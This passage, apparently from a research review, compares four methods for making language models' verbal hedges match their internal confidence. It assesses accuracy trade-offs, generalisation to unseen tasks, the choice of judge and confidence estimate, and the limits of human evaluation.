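A convincing test needs to show that answers are still accurate, that hedges match the model's confidence, and that the gains extend to new tasks. It should also include human readers and use a different confidence estimate and judge from those used in training. The table applies these checks to the four methods with the most detailed results.

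| Check | MetaFaith | Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Metacognitive feedback | Retrieval-augmented rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy unchanged | Small losses | Small losses, but a large one in a later test | Yes, and it rose | Kept content better than a request to hedge |
| Hedges follow confidence | Unclear | Mostly | Yes | Depends on the confidence signal |
| Gains on unseen tasks | Yes, but not for reasoning models | Only on similar questions | Partly | Yes, on three question sets |
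| Separate estimate and judge | One judge, no training | Separate judge, similar estimate | Similar estimate | No |
| Human readers tested | Preferences only | No | Preferences only | No, only model raters |

**Accuracy.** The largest loss of accuracy was Qwen3-8B's fall from 55% to 38% after Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The developers of a rival method ran this test, which included tasks such as mathematics that Eikema and colleagues had not designed their method for. Faithfulness is also a poor guide to which model to use. With MetaFaith instructions, GPT-5 scored only 0.61 for faithfulness, below the 0.84 of Llama 3.1 8B with metacognitive feedback, but it answered 69% of questions correctly, compared with Llama's 41%.

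**Hedges in the right places.** After Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the model's answers used the whole range of hedges, so a single repeated hedge is unlikely to explain the gain. However, the model often sounded less sure than it should have when its confidence was high. Liu and colleagues tested metacognitive feedback on PopQA by comparing stated and intrinsic confidence at each confidence level, and the two matched about equally well throughout. This is better evidence than the average score, because a single repeated hedge could not match every level.

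Retrieval-augmented rewriting can only be as informative as the signal it starts with. If that signal is the original wording and nearly every answer is a plain statement, the method has little basis for giving different answers different hedges. Using consistency across samples as the signal gave the best results, but it requires 20 answers to each question.

**Unseen tasks.** Faithful Uncertainty Tuning scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback used only PopQA and improved faithfulness on all ten tasks, but the tasks were new only to that stage. The models had already learned to write confidence scores from 1,800 examples drawn from all ten tasks, with the correct scores included. A stricter test of generalisation would leave some tasks out of both stages.

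MetaFaith worked on a wide range of tasks without training. But Gani and colleagues found that its prompts did not carry over to reasoning models, so evaluators need to retest a prompt on each new type of model.

Evidence that a method has improved a model's hedges is stronger when the test uses a different confidence estimate and a different judge from training. Eikema and colleagues used a small program to find contradictions in training and GPT-5 to find them in the test. Changing the judge is a useful safeguard, but training and the test both measured confidence by comparing repeated answers. GPT-5's instructions also contained examples from the dictionary used in training, so the test doesn't show that people would read the hedges the same way. Metacognitive feedback also rewards agreement among repeated answers, and its main score is based on the same idea. A test that estimated confidence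 from token probabilities would show whether the gain depends on comparing repeated answers.

The choice of confidence estimate can greatly change a score. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini's cMFG on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with SAR, which estimates confidence from token probabilities. They conclude that factual calibration methods can harm faithfulness. But SAR only estimates confidence, so the model's hedges may not have changed. The score may have fallen because SAR's estimates are lower than the ratings of decisiveness.

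The judge's instructions also matter. In the MetaFaith study, the judge's ratings of the hedges in 300 short answers correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings. The correlation was only 0.21 with the instructions from the 2024 study that introduced cMFG.

Retrieval-augmented rewriting has the clearest problem, because the same three models rate the hedges and score the rewritten answers. If all three rated "conceivably" as 80% certain, the method would add it to answers that are right 80% of the time. Those answers would then score as well calibrated, even though most people would read them as far less certain.

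People have compared the style of the answers, but none of these tests measured what readers would believe or do. In the metacognitive feedback study, raters preferred the new hedges to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning 98% of the time for naturalness and 95% for helpfulness. But Faithful Uncertainty Tuning produces sentences such as "It is impossible that X directed it", which are easy to beat on both counts. Raters preferred MetaFaith 83% of the time, but that also doesn't show whether its hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones.
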